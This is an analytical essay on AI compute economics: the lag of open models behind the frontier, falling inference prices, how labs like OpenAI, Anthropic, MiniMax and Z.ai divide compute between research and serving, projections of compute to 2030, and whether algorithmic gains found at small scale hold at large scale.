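OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, and LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% the following July. On LM Arena, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 is rated 1,275, and Google's Gemma 2, released a year later with 27 billion parameters, is rated 1,286. Epoch lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, which OpenAI has not confirmed. If that figure is right, GPT-4's parameters would fill about 40 RTX 4090s even at 4 bits each, while Gemma 2's would fit on one.

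Somala and Emberson warn that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The longer lag on LM Arena, where people ask whatever they like, is consistent with this. Three of the four measures also overlap, since the Artificial Analysis index includes both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The parameter limits assume short conversations of 8,000 tokens, although Epoch had found that the average output of reasoning models was growing fivefold a year.

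Epoch AI's later data allow a rough update for 2026. The sparse 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, released in February 2026, fits on an RTX 5090 at 4 bits. Its hosted version scores 144.9 on Epoch's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In Epoch's list of records, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 144.6 in March 2025, eleven months earlier. The margin of error on Qwen's score runs from 141 to 151, which could change the estimated lag by three to six months either way at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. The hosted version may also use more precise numbers than a gaming card has room for. This result covers only one model, but it gives no sign that the lag has grown much beyond a year.

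Open models are closer to the frontier when their size isn't restricted. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found the last date on which the best model overall was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average gap was four months, compared with three in their October 2025 estimate. The gap is six months if an open model must score strictly higher to count as caught up.

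The gap between open and closed models is probably closer to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, which takes the frontier about seven months to gain. Edwards and Emberson add that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that companies with closed models don't always release their best ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap in cyber security at six to seven months, and the best open model there was the Chinese GLM-5.3.

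### How fast the price of a fixed ability falls

Prices cover closed models too, but they depend on competition and profit margins as well as on computing. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these influences. They recovered old price lists from the Internet Archive and multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the cheapest price on offer at the time. They then fitted

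log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

where t is time and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ gives the change in price over time at a fixed score.

Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and late 2025. It fell somewhat more slowly for open models, which should sell at close to cost because any company can host them. Gundlach and colleagues divided the fall for open models by the fall in hardware prices and attribute the remaining factor of about three a year to better algorithms. This factor is the most relevant to running compute because it estimates how much less computation the same result takes. They had so little data on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, that the results for that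 test are compatible with no progress.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, which is a much wider range. Gundlach and colleagues think their own figures are lower partly because they count the tokens each model uses. A reasoning model can have a low price per token and still be expensive to use because it writes so many tokens. Epoch's study also began in 2023 and included far fewer models.

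Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a far slower decline. He combined 21,024 posted prices with an ability score θ for each model, which he estimated from 64 benchmarks, and fitted

log(price per token) = α + β × θ + δ(month)

Here δ(month) shows how the price of equal ability changes from month to month. That price fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a margin of error from 10% to 59%. Existing models hardly became cheaper. Nearly all of the fall came from new models released at about the same price as weaker ones, and half of it came in two months, February and September 2025. The estimates show no fall from January to July 2026.

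His result depends on which benchmarks are included. Six of the nine he could check showed signs that newer models might have seen the questions in training. Leaving those six out barely changed the models' ranking but lowered the central estimate to about 30% a year.

Zhu also examined the price per completed task but could not establish whether it had fallen or risen. His token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which he had to apply to every earlier month, and he withdrew a per-task result that appeared in the paper's first version. He notes that Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch estimate that the cost of doing tasks at a given level falls thirteenfold per year, based on the cheapest option across all models, reasoning settings and token budgets. He couldn't test their estimate because he had per-task prices for only 14 of the 87 models on their list.

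| Estimate | Price it follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Whole benchmark, best-value models | 5- to 10-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | Whole task, cheapest route | 13-fold |
| Zhu | One token, average over the market | 1.7-fold |

Measuring price per token instead of per task can't explain why Zhu's decline is the slowest. If models use more tokens for each task, the price per task should fall more slowly than the price per token, but here it falls faster. A more likely reason is that he averages over everything on sale, while the others follow the best deals. This explains only part of the gap, because the cheapest price per token in his data for a model in the top quarter of ability as of January 2025 fell about 2.3-fold a year, well short of fivefold. The rest may come from the period, since both of his rates start in January 2025, nine months later than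 Gundlach's, and include the first half of 2026, when prices were flat.

An average like Zhu's is the right measure of what customers pay. The cheapest way to get an ability is a better guide to the minimum computing it requires, because purchases at higher prices don't show how little computing would have been enough.

### Why the newest abilities still cost more

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running each new model on a benchmark, whatever its score, stayed level or rose. Running some models on SWE-bench Verified costs thousands of dollars. They think customers' demand for quality has offset the savings by leading to larger models and longer reasoning.

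An answer can cost more even when tokens get cheaper, if it uses enough of them. For example, if the price per token falls by 40% in a year while the output grows fivefold, an answer costs three times as much.

Agents use even more tokens. An agent is a model that works in a loop, taking an action such as running a program, reading the result and deciding what to do next. *OWE-Bench* (2026) reports that on a test of long engineering projects, attempts by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 210.7 million tokens and cost $105 each. Attempts by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 88.8 million tokens but cost $235 each, because its tokens were about five times as expensive.

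Most of those tokens are probably text the model had already seen, because an agent has to take its whole history into account at every step. In the coding tasks of *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), about nine in ten tokens were old input whose intermediate results the server had kept. Newly written tokens made up about 3% of the total but half the cost. According to SemiAnalysis, the stored results of long conversations fill the GPU's own memory, so operators have to move some of them to slower memory or disks.

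How much a model can do also depends on how long it is allowed to work. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 14.7% on *OWE-Bench* when an attempt cost about $1.40 and 41.2% when it cost $52, so the score rose less than threefold for 37 times the money. The model may have the same ability at the lower budget, but it is much less reliable. Costs also vary widely between models. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports that one data-analysis task cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents with a GLM model.

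Part of the increase comes from giving models bigger jobs, which would also cost more if people did them. A $100 attempt may be cheap if it replaces a week of an engineer's time. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, therefore compares a model's cost with that of a person doing the same task. It looks for the longest task that a model has a 50% chance of completing for less than a set share of the human cost, using shares from 1/4 down to 1/32. Models fail more often on longer tasks, but when they succeed, they are more likely to stay under the cost limit.

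The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that heavy use of computing at run time will be a lasting burden, because a company pays for it every time someone uses the model but pays for training only once. A reply published by Epoch AI accepts much of his analysis but doubts that the burden will last, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls so quickly. Both can be right, because each ability gets cheaper after it appears, but users who always want the latest one never benefit from the lower cost.

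Hardware and software are adapting to agents. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing could serve about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Demand may still outgrow supply. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the supply of tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold. It called the comparison difficult but expected a shortage. The article behind that estimate predicts that access to the best models will become more expensive, while everyday users switch to smaller ones that soon match today's best.

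### Is there a floor?

If developers had come close to fully optimising a system for some ability, the price of that ability should now be falling only as fast as hardware improves. Gundlach and colleagues found one result a little like this. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the models with the highest GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold a year for those with the lowest.

But there are other explanations. Few developers have a reason to keep refining models that score so badly, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation and sparse designs may have helped the stronger models more. The flat prices Zhu found in early 2026 are also weak evidence of a minimum, because a chip shortage would stop prices from falling too. So nobody has yet measured a minimum for any of these abilities.

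There is no trend at all for abilities that no model has. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, points out that the cost of reaching a fixed score is finite only if the model can reach it. Every decline described above started after somebody had built a model with the ability, usually a large one that smaller models could then learn from.

Past rates still give a conditional estimate. Suppose the first AGI needs 1,000 gaming cards. If better algorithms cut that number threefold a year and the cards don't improve, getting down to one card would take a little over six years. At the 31-fold rate, which includes cheaper hardware and stronger competition, it would take about two years. Byrnes allows researchers about three years to improve the first system, so his gaming PC is plausible if progress is fairly quick, or if the first system needs far fewer than 1,000 cards.

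## Where AI companies' computing power goes

AI companies rent chips both to run finished models and to build new ones, so their spending on each gives a rough comparison of the computing power used. In the best-studied case, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on compute to serve users. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released.

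### How Epoch reached its figures for OpenAI

The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and journalists later saw. OpenAI put training compute at $3 billion and inference at $1.8 billion. It also listed $1 billion for research compute, which was part of a larger cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which puts the full cost of research compute in 2024 at $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch added the two together.

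The documents included projections for the last quarter of the year and presumably left out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch thinks the totals are about right, because OpenAI took in around $3.7 billion in 2024 and still made a large loss.

To estimate the cost of final training runs, Epoch looked at the models that OpenAI released or announced from the end of March 2024 to the end of March 2025, since companies train a model some months before they release it. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive of these, Epoch multiplied the number of GPUs by the hours they ran and the hourly rent. It gave a range for each of these figures, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona.

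| GPT-4.5's final run | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| H100 GPUs | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 165 |
| Rent per GPU-hour | $1.50 | $3 |
| Cost if all three are low or all high | $130 million | $1.2 billion |

The middle of these ranges gives about $390 million. For the other models Epoch started from the number of operations and converted it into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × rent per GPU-hour

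Epoch estimates that training GPT-4o took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The middle of that range costs nearly $60 million at $2.12 per chip-hour and 23% utilisation, which is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. Some of Epoch's other ranges are much wider. Its range for the video model Sora Turbo spans a factor of 100, and it puts the extra training of the o-series reasoning models at 1% to 30% of the compute used to train the models they started from.

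Epoch's central estimate is that all the final runs accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending. Different assumptions about amortisation change this share by only a few percentage points. If OpenAI spread its research compute over four years, the R&D total rises to $7 billion and the share falls to about 7%. If the $1 billion was the whole cost, the share is 12%. Either way, most of the money went on experiments, synthetic data (material that a model generates for training), basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

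### Two Chinese companies open their books

OpenAI's use of computing power in 2024 might have been unusual. In January 2026 two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI), listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose their R&D compute spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares these amounts with the estimated cost of the models each company had released.

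| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Final runs' share | Final runs' cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Denain and Wu applied the same cost formula to 50,000 random combinations of utilisation, rent and, where a company hadn't disclosed enough, the size of the run. They assumed utilisation of 15% to 35% for ordinary training. Utilisation is lower for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from the results, because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts. For that stage, their main text gives a range of 5% to 20%, but their appendix gives 1% to 10%. The lower range would make the final runs more expensive and raise their share.

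MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final training run cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. That is a lower bound because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo.

The Chinese shares could be too high for two reasons. Z.ai's R&D figure covers only the computing it rented, not the hardware it owned. Epoch AI elsewhere assigns MiniMax $142 million of R&D compute for the first nine months of 2025, so a full year should have cost more than $141 million. None of these corrections would make final runs the larger part of the budget at any of the three companies.

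### Is serving users overtaking research?

Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. In its share prospectus, the company has since reported a total of $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*. That is about 8% more than Epoch's two figures combined. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of this spending went to final training runs.

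One might expect inference to take over as these companies gain customers. At Anthropic its share has fallen. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives estimates for the first half of each year:

| Anthropic's compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
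| Free use, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Customers' share fell from 44% to 27% while revenue rose fourteenfold. The last row, which grew from about half of the total to two thirds, includes running Claude models for Anthropic's own staff. Running a finished model becomes part of development compute when the model writes code for the next one, but the accounts don't show how much compute is used this way.

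Inference took about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts it at roughly half in 2025. Leaked accounts suggest a slightly smaller share. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained the accounts, and the Financial Times confirmed them with people who knew the figures, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). TechSpot reports from the accounts that the cost of revenue, which is largely inference, rose from $2.65 billion to $7.5 billion. Total R&D spending rose from $7.81 billion to $19.18 billion, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, presumably mostly for computing.

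The trend may not have continued in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, and Sacra, an investment research site, gives a projection of $14.1 billion for inference. If both figures are right, inference would fall back to less than 30% of OpenAI's compute spending.

### What a large experiment budget can prove

The budgets show that the critics are right that building a model costs several times as much as its final training run. But the budgets give only indirect evidence of whether compute is the binding constraint, because that depends on what more compute would achieve.

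In economic theory, a company that spends its money well buys chips and hires people until an extra dollar spent on either brings the same gain. A 1% increase in the larger item then has the larger effect because it is worth more dollars. Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of 2025, so by this reasoning 1% more computing would have helped it about two and a half times as much as 1% more staff. This is some evidence for the building claim, but the reasoning holds only for small changes. Doubling the chips could bring much less if the researchers run out of good experiments, and how soon that happens depends on σ. The companies are also trying to make products they can sell, which may take different research from the work that would bring AGI soonest.

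Anthropic's managers evidently believe that experiments are worth far more than the revenue the same chips could earn from customers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company books its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said it could go bankrupt if growth fell short of its forecast by a year. A company that had bought too much could run many experiments on its spare chips, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have had any. It told investors that customers consistently wanted more computing than it had. In the first half of 2026, each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in almost seven dollars of revenue. Additional customers might have paid less than existing ones, but Anthropic was still giving up a lot of money by keeping chips in research.

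The category is also a mixture. Spending on synthetic data partly makes up for a shortage of good text, so a company with better data might need fewer chips. And a dollar does not buy the same amount of arithmetic everywhere. Denain and Wu point out that chips stand idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail or researchers stop to find errors. If final runs get twice as many operations out of each dollar, OpenAI's 9.6% of spending becomes 17.5% of the FLOP. (Economists who want to estimate σ usually have to assume a figure for research compute, because companies so rarely disclose one.)

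A shortage of compute for experiments may have changed OpenAI's plans for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5's final training probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Companies had learned to improve a model greatly through reinforcement learning after the main training run on text. In Epoch's illustration, spending $2 million on this later training gave a model with a $20 million main run the performance that used to take $200 million. OpenAI could have applied the method to a model of GPT-4.5's size, but Epoch thinks it lacked the training data, or the compute or time for the necessary experiments. OpenAI was also under competitive pressure to release something soon.

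This is an outsider's reconstruction, and it doesn't identify which of the three shortages was worst. It does show that final training compute can be a very misleading measure of development. The final run shrank, but Epoch expected OpenAI's spending on R&D compute to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### Companies with a tenth of the compute

If development compute determines how fast AI companies advance, those with much less of it should fall far behind. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best-known example of a company doing well with less compute. Its reasoning model R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks within months of o1's release. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites an estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training R1 and a speculative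 estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1.

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so a company with a tenth as much has what OpenAI had about 20 months earlier. Yet the best open models, many of them Chinese, trail the frontier by roughly four to seven months, much less than one would expect from computing power alone.

They could have closed the gap by having better ideas, copying other people's, or learning from other companies' models. DeepSeek did invent important methods, including MLA, which compresses the stored context, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. Epoch suggests that a shortage of chips pushes researchers towards risky ideas that save compute, while a company with huge training runs has more to lose if an untested idea fails. But Epoch also notes that modern language models built on the transformer design, the laws describing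 how they improve with scale, and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of chips. Those companies also had money for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for local prices, so it's unclear how much of the companies' success came from compute.

Copying is much easier than discovery because the copier knows the goal is reachable. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published only limited information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less training compute. In the hypothetical search from the opening section, companies that come after the first don't have to test as many designs because they start with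 a good idea of which one works.

A company can also train its model on the output of a rival's model, which is called distillation. Alibaba's small Qwen models were distilled from R1 in this way. Anthropic accuses MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose, and DeepSeek and the Chinese company Moonshot of doing the same on a smaller scale. Epoch thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from these exchanges. About 4 billion are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model.

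How much compute distillation saves depends on the test. When developers distilled R1 into Qwen networks, the networks reached scores that would otherwise have taken several times more pre-training compute on GPQA Diamond, and at least hundreds of times more on a mathematics test. Smaller networks gain less. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, but a distilled network with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 33.8%. Epoch guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed by several times on broader measures, which is less than the factor of ten that the poorer companies need. It concludes that compute remains the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier.

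Even with distillation, these companies still need to run their own experiments. A company that could simply copy other models would spend most of its R&D compute on final training runs. MiniMax spends a larger share on them than OpenAI, which fits its alleged use of Claude, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion because they compare only three companies and their estimates have wide intervals. Reasoning is probably one area where copying isn't enough, because a model has to learn much of it by trial and error on practice tasks that its developer must build and run.

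The comparison has a large flaw as a natural experiment because the companies with few chips could use what the companies with many chips had learned. It shows that reaching a known level of capability takes far less compute than reaching it first. A fair test of the claim about the compute needed to build a system would require a company with a tenth of the compute and no access to anyone else's results or models, but no such company exists.

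### How much compute will there be by 2030?

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that, if developers were willing to pay for it, a training run could reach about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute. It calculated a separate limit for each resource that might run short.

| Possible shortage | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
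| Power at sites across the US | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Time for steps that must follow one another | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch expected power to run short first. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers to double that, and training to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

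If final runs remain around a tenth of R&D spending, a company that trains on 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP on development in total, or less if its experiments use chips inefficiently. The final run alone is a fifth of the 10³⁰ FLOP that Karnofsky's ratio implies for an AGI running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

Two years after the projection, hardware is arriving at least as fast as it requires. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 two years earlier. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. That is close to what the 2030 run would need, but it is spread over many sites, and much of it is used to serve users and run experiments. By the 2024 estimate, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take the equivalent of about 22 million H100s.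 If OpenAI's computing power kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach that level before the end of 2027.

Training runs have grown more slowly than the hardware. As of September 2025, most leading models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, because companies were gaining more from reinforcement learning on smaller models. Epoch expected larger runs to return, but it has had little data on closed models since early 2025, so outsiders can't say how far the newest models fall behind the 2024 trend.

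For a while, a few developers can also increase their computing power faster than the world's supply of chips grows, by taking a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power the five largest developers were using in December 2025, measured in H100s.

| Developer | Equivalent H100s | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
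| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Together, the five developers had the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by then. If data centres take three months to install new chips, 16 million were in operation and the five developers had 38% of them. If installation takes six months, 12 million were in operation and the developers had about half. The rest went to other companies' language models, image and video generation, biology, and the systems that choose what people see on social media.

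That leaves room for only a few more years of unusually fast growth. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. After five years they would have about 80%, and from then on they could grow only as fast as the industry. To keep quadrupling, they would need world spending on AI hardware to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks that would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

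Supply is already tight. The price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in 2026, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies' capital spending of nearly $700 billion that year would still not meet demand. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* attributes Anthropic's return to an operating loss mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity. The company has promised to buy or lease about $895 billion of computing, half of it before December 2030. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is not the immediate obstacle.

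The same chips could also run finished models. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. A shortage of chips for experiments would therefore not prevent a hardware overhang. If developers' compute starts to grow more slowly around 2029, Epoch doesn't expect progress to stop, because chips will still improve and companies can keep training new models on existing chips.

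## Experiments: do ideas found with little compute work at scale?

AI companies spend most of their research compute on experiments and other development work, but their budgets don't show how large an experiment has to be. If a small model is enough to show that a new method works, researchers can test many ideas with the compute of one big run. The hypothetical search from the opening section takes 83 years because each of its 100,000 trials is a full training run. If a trial a thousandth of that size were just as informative, the same million chips would finish in a month. The claim that compute limits how soon people can build AGI therefore depends heavily on whether small trials reliably predict what works at scale.

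### Gains that grow with scale

Researchers often measure an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain (CEG), which is the compute the old method needs to reach some level of performance divided by the compute the new method needs to reach it. An improvement is compute-independent if its CEG is about the same in small and large training runs. It is compute-dependent if it helps little or even does harm in small runs but brings a large gain in large ones.

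A simple model shows how a gain can grow. As training compute C increases, a language model's prediction error, or loss, falls towards a floor. The part above the floor shrinks roughly as a power of C. Suppose it equals A × C^(−a) with the old method and B × C^(−b) with the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives

CEG = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

where C is the compute the old method uses. If a and b are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger, the gain keeps growing. With invented exponents of 0.08 for the old method and 0.10 for the new one, a method worth 2× in a small run is worth over 30× in a run a million times larger.

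In principle, researchers could train a series of small models, measure both exponents and calculate how much the new method would gain at full size. But the further they extrapolate, the more a small error in either exponent distorts the prediction. For example, if the old method's exponent is really 0.085, the predicted gain falls by half.

### The XLab study

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) asked whether language models could keep improving if governments restricted access to chips. They reviewed seven advances and estimated most of the gains from published results. They classified each advance by how its benefits changed with scale, and if only the largest models used an advance, they took that as a hint that its benefits depended on scale.

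They then tested five of the seven on two small networks modelled on OpenAI's GPT-2, training each version for 50,000 steps. All the methods apply to the transformer, the design behind current language models, which compares each token with others through a mechanism called attention. Sparse attention skips many of these comparisons, and multi-query attention reduces the data stored about earlier tokens. RoPE encodes the positions of tokens, layer normalisation keeps values inside the network in a steady range, and FlashAttention does the same calculation while moving less data to and from memory.

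| Advance | XLab's class | CEG from published results | Measured, 50M parameters | Measured, 110M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | – | – |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11 | – | – |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| RoPE | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
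| FlashAttention | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three combined | Independent | – | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The team concluded that models would keep improving even if the world's computing power stopped growing, but that the biggest advances have been compute-dependent. One member, Josephson (2025), put this more strongly in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, writing that the largest advances "needed to have large amounts of compute to develop and validate" and that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain. Multiplying the team's own estimates and comparing them on a logarithmic scale gives 86–89%.

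The experiments are too small to support much of this. The larger network has only about twice as many parameters as the smaller one, and the team did not test the two advances with the biggest gains. The combined gain of the compute-independent methods also fell by almost half between the two sizes, though by definition it should have stayed about the same. Some of the printed results are inconsistent. In the larger network, sparse attention and multi-query attention both reached a lower loss than the baseline, so by the paper's formula each should have a CEG of at least 1, but the paper lists 0.96 and 0.93. Correcting this would help the team's case, since both methods would then go from harmful to useful as the network grew.

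The label "compute-dependent" also covers methods whose benefits can be found in small experiments. Multi-query attention mainly makes a finished model write faster, which is more valuable when the model is large. But its inventor had already measured a twelvefold speed-up in writing on a modest translation model in 2019, before people needed it. Sanderson and colleagues accept in their paper that people often discover such methods in smaller experiments. They base the label on where a method's benefits are fully realised.

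### Explaining a 22,000-fold gain

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) drew on more than 200 published results and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved every eight or nine months since 2012. By 2023 that came to a factor of about 22,000. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind this number by testing them one at a time. (Gundlach also worked on *The Price of Progress*.)

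They began with a small modern transformer, replaced individual components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it then took to reach the same loss. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The complete modern design needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even when they included generous published estimates for better data and other improvements they hadn't tested, the total gain stayed below a factor of 100, which left a factor of about 290 to explain.

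They found most of it by varying the size of the networks. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9× to 29× as they moved to lower losses. Removing the improvements made since 2017 barely changed the transformer's exponent. The second scale-dependent change was the switch to the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and training data. Extended to the compute of a large 2023 training run, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate is

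352 (LSTM to early transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla's rule) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

On a logarithmic scale, the first two factors make up 88% of the total. The estimate is still lower than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data, many small inventions or an error in the exponents could explain the gap.

Training a 29-million-parameter network in Chinchilla's proportions takes roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure of 352 is extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude. The two changes keep their majority share if the gap between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller, but the exact multipliers are much less certain. Few people have tried to tune LSTMs at different sizes, and a better-tuned LSTM might have scaled better. The study also stops in 2023, before companies began to get large gains from reinforcement learning.

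If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a stream of new ideas came from one, the 2017 transformer, whose advantage grew as companies spent more on compute. They illustrate this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. On this view, a limit on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, because companies could no longer get the efficiency gains that come with greater scale.

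### Did the big advances need big experiments?

A method can help mostly at large scale and still take little compute to discover. The published training compute for the original transformer is 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the basic version and 2.3 × 10¹⁹ for the larger one. An RTX 4090 running at full speed would do that much arithmetic in 11 hours for the basic version and just over three days for the larger one. In Gundlach's experiments, the modern transformer was already 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP, which takes the same card 12 seconds. So the evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale doesn't show that anyone needed a large cluster to notice it.

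Earlier comparisons had given mixed answers. Hestness and colleagues in 2017 and Bansal and colleagues in 2022 found that changing the architecture made little difference to the scaling exponents. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs at modelling speech, but that small LSTMs were more efficient than small transformers. A researcher who had tried only small speech models could therefore have rejected the transformer. XLab relied on Droppo and Elibol's result when it classed the transformer as compute-dependent.

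Nobody knows how often something like this has happened. Both studies cover methods that survived, and most of these probably had to look good in a small test first. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods may make small models worse and large ones better. Researchers who test ideas only on small models would never find such methods, and the methods would be missing from the record.

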